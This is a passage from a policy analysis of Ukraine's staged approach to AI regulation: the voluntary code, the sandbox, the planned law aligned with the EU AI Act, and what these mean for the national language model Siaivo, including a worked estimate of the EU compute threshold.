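The ministry's other commercial argument was the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow EU rules outside the EU. Adapting a product to each country's law takes extra engineers, lawyers and internal procedures, so it is often cheaper for a company that sells in many countries to make one version that meets the strictest rules. The EU market is too big for most international companies to give up, so the strictest rules they must meet are often the EU's.

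According to Kaprytsia, the Act can apply directly to Ukrainian firms if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. But Kaprytsia considers contracts the greater risk for most Ukrainian service companies, because European clients who have to comply with the Act will pass their obligations on to them. The Act also treats a company as the provider if it sells someone else's high-risk system under its own brand, so the company can take on more duties than it expects.

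The Brussels effect is a strong reason for Ukraine not to write rules that conflict with the Act, since its exporters would then have to follow two sets. It is a weaker reason to copy the Act into Ukrainian law, because exporters will follow the Act anyway and a Ukrainian version would mostly add duties for companies that sell only at home. The better reason to copy it is to protect people in Ukraine, who otherwise could not rely on the Act against those companies.

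### What the EU asked for in April 2024

In April 2024, EU officials met representatives of Ukraine and Moldova to explain how candidate countries should adopt EU digital law. They wanted Ukraine to transpose the AI Act, meaning to write its provisions into national law, before accession. They also wanted a supervisory body to exist by then, with enough experience to enforce the rules from the first day. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, so the Act could in theory take effect in Ukraine on accession without transposition, but the officials ruled out waiting for that. The Ukrainian original of the White Paper describes transposition as in effect the only path, in blunter terms than the English translation.

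The EU also told Ukraine that relying on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law would not be an adequate alternative to transposing the Act. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its convention requires states to hold those responsible for AI systems accountable for harm to human rights, but lets each state choose the legal means. Petriv and Spesyvtseva call it the first binding treaty on AI and say Ukraine joined it in 2025.

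The EU did not insist that provisions start in Ukraine on the same dates as in the Act, and the ministry's plan for gradual adoption depends on this. The ministry concluded that Ukraine could delay parts of the Act but should not fill the gaps with rules borrowed from other countries.

A year later Fedorov took a looser position on the content. "We definitely won't adopt European acts word for word," he said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025), adding that Ukraine lacked a developed AI market that needed strict regulation. Ukraine could word its law differently and still follow the White Paper, but different obligations would be hard to reconcile with what the EU had asked for. In March 2026 the European Commission made alignment with its AI standards one of the conditions for accession, according to Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will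 Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026).

### Tools to protect people before there is a law

Several of the tools planned for the first stage now exist, including a regulatory sandbox, a code of conduct and sector-specific recommendations. The ministry has made less progress with the impact assessment, the labels and the complaints scheme, which were meant to address risks to people more directly.

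The human rights impact assessment was the most important of these, because other tools depended on it. A company would answer questions about its product to rate the product's impact on human rights as low, medium or high. The ministry would use the rating to help choose products for the sandbox, mainly those with a medium or high impact. Companies outside the sandbox could use the rating to get advice from a planned legal aid platform.

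The ministry intended to adapt the Council of Europe's Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment (HUDERIA). According to Petriv and Spesyvtseva, assessors first identify a system's risks, then assess its impact and how its owners govern it, and then look for ways to reduce the harm and evaluate the system. HUDERIA is not binding, and states can adopt all or part of it. It would only partly prepare companies for the AI Act. Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on lists of uses, so a company could not tell from a "medium" HUDERIA result which of the Act's duties applied to it.

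The ministry planned to take part in a HUDERIA pilot and then adapt the method between 2024 and 2026, according to the timetable on its *Regulation* page. dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* (2026) reported that the ministry had held a series of workshops by June 2026, but the ministry did not list a finished Ukrainian version among its achievements.

Voluntary labelling was supposed to work like the ingredients list on food. A developer would fill in a web form about the system's training data, its algorithms and the range of decisions it can make. The form could also cover privacy, human checks and measures against bias. The developer would then receive a label for its website, with a link to the answers. The label is separate from the marking of AI-generated pictures or text that the EU AI Act requires. The ministry stressed that a label would not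 be a certificate, and let developers decide how much to disclose. That protects trade secrets but weakens the comparison with food, since food producers can't choose which ingredients to list. Developers would also be less likely to take part if they had more to hide.

The ministry does not appear to have launched the labels. They are missing from its June 2026 list of results, and in March 2026 *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Kozhukhar and Petrenko, 2026) still described the labels and the legal aid platform as measures the White Paper provides for.

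The idea of "trusted flaggers" in the complaints proposal came from the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. A user who thought an AI service had violated human rights would complain to a Ukrainian NGO. The NGO would check whether the service had broken its own terms of use, reject weak complaints and send the rest to the company, which would give them priority. Two organisations, Digital Security Lab and CEDEM, had agreed in principle to take on this role.

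The ministry calculated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Google could cover about 84% of possible human rights violations, because these companies held 84% of the market for generative AI models and platforms. But a company's share of the market need not match its share of the harm, and the agreements would not cover, for example, a bank that unfairly refuses loans using its own scoring system. The scheme could still have let users reach a company faster than an ordinary complaint form would. It does not seem to have started. The ministry's June 2026 list also omits it, and Petriv and Spesyvtseva do not mention it in their 2025 report, although they work for one of the two NGOs.

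### Why defence is exempt

The ministry excluded military AI from both stages. In 2023 Fedorov said that AI was already helping Ukraine to track Russian equipment and troops, shoot down missiles and guide drones. The ministry argued that restricting such systems alone would only put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia, which would not do the same. It thought limits belonged in international humanitarian law, through a new convention or changes to existing ones, with a mechanism to check that states comply.

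This exemption is consistent with the plan to copy the EU, because the AI Act also exempts systems for military, defence and national security purposes. But Petriv and Spesyvtseva point out that the Act does apply to military systems that are also used for civilian purposes or law enforcement. The ministry did not explain in the White Paper where it would draw the line between exempt and regulated uses. This matters because many Ukrainian companies develop technology for the war that may later have civilian buyers.

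Petriv and Spesyvtseva also want rules for AI in national security, including its use in border checks and in detecting cyber threats. They recommend that Ukrainian law require a human to make the final decision in critical cases and ban full autonomy in those cases. The ministry's argument about Russia is much less persuasive for border-control software than for drones at the front.

### Criticism of the voluntary stage

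Parliament's research service made the main objection in *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчого регулювання використання технологій штучного інтелекту* (2026), warning that the lack of a comprehensive law puts fundamental rights at risk. Ukrainian institutions, including the Supreme Court's staff and a defence university, have written their own rules for using AI. The service considers these rules useful but no replacement for legislation, because they bind only the institutions that adopt them. Petriv and Spesyvtseva likewise see a legal framework as the state's first task. They want it to settle whether the developer, supplier, user or state is liable for an AI system's decisions.

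Vitek (2025) noted in *AI Policy Corner*, a Purdue University review, that the first stage relies heavily on companies' willingness to take part, because the state has few resources of its own.

The ministry had anticipated part of this criticism. The White Paper states that companies must still obey existing law, especially personal data law, which already gives people a right to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences. The ministry and the Ombudsman, who supervises data protection, have also published recommendations on applying that law to AI.

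This answer is correct but incomplete. Ukraine's data protection law dates from 2010, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, and the research service found that Ukraine had only partly implemented the EU's newer GDPR. Parliament has given only preliminary approval to a replacement bill registered in October 2022. In making its case for a regulator, the ministry argued that a ban and the right to go to court are not enough to stop harm from AI. By the same reasoning, an old law enforced by an Ombudsman with many other duties is unlikely to be enough either. Reforming data protection faster would have strengthened people's rights during the voluntary stage without requiring Ukraine to be among the first to regulate AI.

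## How far have the voluntary rules gone, and what would a law mean for the national model?

Fourteen Ukrainian technology companies have signed a voluntary code of conduct on AI, but Kyivstar is not among them. Experts have reviewed 15 products in the state's regulatory sandbox. A working group began preparing an AI law in June 2026, but there was no sign of a published draft by early December. Siaivo is therefore subject to Ukraine's general laws and to the contracts behind its training data, but not yet to any binding rules written for AI.

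### What the companies promised

The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2024) has eight principles, which cover risk management, safety, privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight, public awareness and intellectual property. It excludes defence and national security. The ministry, its expert committee on AI and CEDEM initiated the code, which dates from December 2024. The signatories include the writing assistant Grammarly, the software maker MacPaw, the IT services company SoftServe and the taxi service Uklon.

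Some of the duties are substantial. For example, signatories must disclose the sources of their training data and let users challenge an AI decision that has legal or other significant consequences for them. But most of the practical measures are only examples of what compliance "may include". One of these optional measures is to refrain from social scoring and from manipulating people's behaviour, practices that the EU AI Act bans.

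Companies also commit only as far as their internal policies, confidentiality agreements and other contracts allow. In the first phase, a company complies if it carries out at least one example of the principles and describes it in its report. It could comply by training its staff in cybersecurity, even if its product discriminated against users.

Oleksandr Krakovetsky, head of the software company DevRain, worried that following all the principles would make any real project take too long and cost too much, according to Українська правда's *Ethical implementation of AI*. The one-example rule removes most of that burden for now. His other criticism, that ethics has no clear and universal criteria, is stronger. He asked whether a company breaks the code by using OpenAI's services while copyright holders are suing OpenAI. The code commits companies to respect copyright but does not settle such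 cases.

### Who checks them

In June 2025, 14 companies signed a memorandum founding a self-regulatory body. The signatories are the same as the code's, except that Yieldy signed instead of BlueBird. CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association, an industry group, run the secretariat. Krakovetsky pointed out that the companies had formally only signed a memorandum, which has no legal force.

The companies had commercial reasons to join. The founder of EVE.calls, which makes voice AI, called membership an investment in the trust of the EU and international partners, and MacPaw expected it to help companies prepare for the coming law. Maria Shevchuk, executive director of the IT Ukraine Association, also spoke of trust and international partnerships in the association's *ITU joins the secretariat of Ukraine's first self-regulatory organisation*.

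Under the memorandum, each company must report by 31 January on the previous year. The secretariat reviews the reports and can audit the companies. If it finds a breach, it can issue a warning or demand corrections and an extra report. For repeated breaches, it can ask the members to expel the company, which takes a simple majority of those voting. Expulsion is the heaviest penalty and means removal from a public list.

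In the reporting template, a company notes whether each principle applies, names the internal documents that cover it and gives the date of their last review. Confirmation by an independent third party is optional. The memorandum requires companies to report any violations they find, but the template has no field for them.

The first reports, for 2025, were due in January 2026. CEDEM's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the reporting duty, but no company's report appears to be public. The code allows this, since signatories share their annual reports with one another and have to publish only general material, such as blog posts about AI.

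This secrecy undermines the scheme, because reputation only works as a penalty if clients and journalists can see which companies did badly. The reports can show the secretariat that a company has written policies and put someone in charge of them, but not that its products treat people fairly. Having those policies in place is useful preparation for a law that will require documentation. Publishing the reports would be an easy improvement. Krakovetsky suggested going further, with independent checks and certification for products that affect people's lives and safety.

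Kyivstar is on neither list, and there is no sign that it joined later. It would probably qualify, since an applicant needs only one of four kinds of evidence of AI work, such as an in-house team of specialists. Signing would commit it to disclosing the sources of Siaivo's training data, which would be more useful than most of what the current signatories report.

### The sandbox and the recommendations

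The regulatory sandbox gives companies advice on AI and blockchain products before they put them on the market. The ministry coordinates it, and the state's Innovation Development Fund organises it and helps participants assess their products' safety, legal compliance and intellectual property rights, as Kozhukhar and Petrenko describe.

In about a year the sandbox received 90 applications, and 23 experts helped review 15 AI products, according to the Judicial and Legal Newspaper. The ministry has not said how many of the other applications it rejected and how many are still waiting. The figures also don't show what the experts found or whether any company changed its product as a result.

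An EU sandbox also protects companies from fines under the AI Act if they follow the supervisors' guidance in good faith. Ukraine has no such fines yet, so its sandbox can only offer expertise, which the 90 applications suggest companies want. The state probably benefits mainly from the practice, since a future regulator will need people who have already examined real products.

The ministry has also published 11 sets of recommendations, including some for the media, schools and lawyers. The most relevant to Siaivo is *Рекомендації з відповідальної розробки систем із використанням технологій штучного інтелекту* (2025), which is for developers and has chapters on data, model training and fine-tuning, human rights, and copyright. These chapters cover the main legal problems of building a national model, but Kyivstar does not have to follow the recommendations.

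### The turn to a law

The working group on the AI law first met in June 2026, under a parliamentary committee. It has more than 100 members from government bodies, parliament, civil society and among experts. They discussed how to bring the EU AI Act into Ukrainian law and how to prepare a future regulator, but the ministry has not announced which body that will be or who will pay for it.

Even the goal for 2026 was unclear. Glavcom's *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* (2026) reported that the ministry planned to adopt the law by the end of the year, but also that the working group would develop it during the year. Only developing it was ever realistic, given that Parliament has still not passed the data protection bill from 2022. No draft of the AI law was public in early December, so it will almost certainly not pass in 2026.

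The ministry said in June that Ukraine was successfully completing the stage of self-regulation and was ready for clear legal rules. The evidence is weak. The code has 14 signatories, while the industry survey in the White Paper covered 219 AI companies. A better reason to start work on a law is that it takes years to write and pass, and the EU wants both the law and a working regulator in place before Ukraine joins.

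The Health Ministry may regulate medical AI before Ukraine has a general AI law. In November 2026 it proposed risk-based requirements for medical AI and a ban on systems with unacceptable risk, according to ЮРЛІГА's *Використання ШІ в медицині планують врегулювати на законодавчому рівні* (2026). The proposal uses the AI Act's risk categories, so it should fit a later general law. But if the two texts define the risk levels differently, a company that makes diagnostic software could have two sets of duties for one product.

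### The EU's postponement

The EU has meanwhile delayed its duties for high-risk systems, which were to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and by June the EU had agreed on 2 December 2027, as Економічна правда's *Щось пішло не так* (2026) reported. That date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, including many medical devices, the final July text sets a date of 2 August 2028.

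The delay to the EU's high-risk duties helps Ukraine, because a Ukrainian law passed in 2027 could still take effect at about the same time. The EU's bans have been in force since February 2025 and remain so. Ukraine could copy the bans first, since a ban on social scoring needs far less technical guidance than rules on data quality or documentation.

### Do EU rules suit a country at war?

Oleksii Kostenko, who heads a laboratory on immersive technologies and law at Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences, thinks the EU's rules are not enough because the EU wrote its Act for peaceful uses of AI, while Ukraine uses AI to guide drones and defend against Russian air attacks. Статус's *Європейські закони про ШІ не підходять Україні* (2026) summarises his proposal to build the law around "defensive acceleration", an idea of Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.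 It means developing technology that makes defence cheaper than attack. Kostenko's example is an AI-guided interceptor drone that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a missile worth a million.

EU accession is a strong counterargument, because Ukraine has to adopt the AI Act to join. The Act exempts defence, so it would not restrict Kostenko's interceptor. Ukraine can therefore copy the Act for civilian AI and support defensive technology through separate laws or budgets.

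His objection is more convincing for systems with both civilian and military uses, such as software that searches for saboteurs in footage from city cameras, because the Act's limits on police surveillance could conflict with wartime needs. Kostenko himself does not want the war to become an excuse for unlimited state control. He says the law should set clear limits on how the authorities use AI and guarantee citizens' rights.

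### What binds Siaivo today

Ukraine's 2010 data protection law applies to any personal data in the training texts. Archives, court papers and news articles are full of names, and a language model can repeat parts of its training text word for word. Removing personal data before training is much safer than trying to remove it from a finished model.

Copyright is a harder problem. In Ukraine it does not cover state acts, but it does cover articles, books and many scholarly works, and an archive that owns a manuscript does not necessarily own the right to copy it. InternetUA reported that in August 2026 the developers were already collecting texts while still working out rules on data use and intellectual property. The terms of their agreements with archives and media do not appear to be public. The key term is whether contributors allowed publication as well as training, because the partners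 plan to release their datasets.

In November the government adopted Resolution 1416, which gives the ministry three months to set up a national collection of Ukrainian texts and data for language models, according to InternetUA's *ШІ заговорить українською* (2026). Government bodies must hand over anonymised data within a month of a request, but only as far as their rights to the data allow. The state enterprise Diia compiles the collection and decides on applications for access within ten working days. Applicants must promise to use the data only to develop, train or test language models.

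The three months from mid-November end in mid-February 2027, after Siaivo's planned public launch, so the collection will mainly help later versions. Its access rules also fit poorly with the plan to publish Siaivo's datasets openly. The resolution bars anyone who does business in Russia, Belarus or countries in a military or customs union with them, but anyone, including developers in Russia, can download a dataset from a public website. Kazakhstan is in such a union, so the operator there owned by Kyivstar's parent, VEON, could not use the data. Kyivstar itself should qualify if the rule covers only the applicant's own business.

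Google's licence for Gemma 3 is another contract to respect. It requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on Google's list of prohibited uses. Google released Gemma 4 under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such list, so switching to it should give Ukraine more legal freedom as well as a better model.

The ethics and law committee, one of the four that review Siaivo, seems to have only an advisory role. Neither the ministry nor Kyivstar appears to have published any rule that lets the committee block a release or demand changes to the data. The ministry has more power because it sets the ethical framework under its memorandum with Kyivstar, and it could presumably refuse to take over a model that failed the review. The committee would have more influence if it published its findings, because the ministry would then have to explain any decision to ignore them.

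### What a law would change

A law modelled on the AI Act would regulate Siaivo mostly through its uses. The same model could fall under very different rules:

| Use of Siaivo | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Answering questions in Diia or explaining a lesson in Mriia | Users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Assessing who qualifies for a state benefit | High-risk: risk management, data checks, technical documentation, logs and human oversight |
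| Marking pupils' work in Mriia | High-risk, with the same duties |
| A system made only for the armed forces | Exempt |

The duties in the middle rows would fall on whoever builds the system and, to a lesser extent, on the state body that uses it. A Mriia team that wanted Siaivo to mark essays would need to know what data Kyivstar trained it on and how it performed in tests. If Kyivstar does not keep good records now, it may be impossible to reconstruct that information later.

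Danylo Tsvok, then head of the AI Center, said in November 2025 that the model would also be available for defence, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Neither the code nor the planned law would cover a purely military version, so no civilian regulator would check whether it mistranslated an intercepted message or invented a detail in a report. The armed forces would need their own tests, because the four committees are reviewing a model for general use. The public version would not be exempt, even if it used the same weights as the military one.

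### A worked example: would Siaivo count as a new model?

The AI Act also sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the extra training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

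The number of operations in training is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. If the model stays the same size, the parameters cancel out and the threshold is a third of the original's training tokens. Google gives the token counts in its technical report on Gemma 3:

| Size of Gemma 3 | Original training tokens | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 4 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
| 12 billion parameters | 12 trillion | 4 trillion |
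| 27 billion parameters | 14 trillion | 4.67 trillion |

The known Ukrainian data consists of 17 billion tokens in Malyuk and perhaps another 10 billion or so from the State Archives. Training once on all this text would reach 2% of the threshold for a model the size of Siaivo's 4-billion-parameter prototype, and 0.6% of the threshold for the largest Gemma 3. On these figures, Google would remain the provider, and Kyivstar would have no duties of this kind.

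The case of the large Siaivo is less certain, because Google does not appear to have published how many tokens Gemma 4 was trained on. If a developer can neither find nor estimate the computation used to train the original model, the guidelines set a fixed figure instead. For a model below the Act's "systemic risk" level, the threshold is then a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². A model with 27 billion parameters would reach that after training on only about 206 billion tokens, or fewer than eight passes through the same text.

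Kyivstar could reach this lower threshold quite easily. It originally expected to use at least 64 Nvidia processors at peak. If these were H100s working at 40% of a one-petaflop maximum, they would perform 3.3 × 10²² operations in about 15 days. They would need almost a year to reach the 4.67-trillion-token threshold.

Kyivstar has not published the large model's size, how many tokens it was trained on, or how much of that text was in languages other than Ukrainian. The total number of training operations would be enough to check Siaivo against the fixed threshold.

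If Siaivo exceeded the applicable threshold, its provider would need to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, even if the model were open. It is also unclear who the provider would be, since Kyivstar trains the model but the state plans to take it over and publish it.

The AI Act does not yet apply in Ukraine, so none of these duties binds Siaivo there. They could still apply in the EU as soon as the partners release the weights, because the Commission counts posting a model on a public download site as putting it on the EU market, wherever its developer is based.
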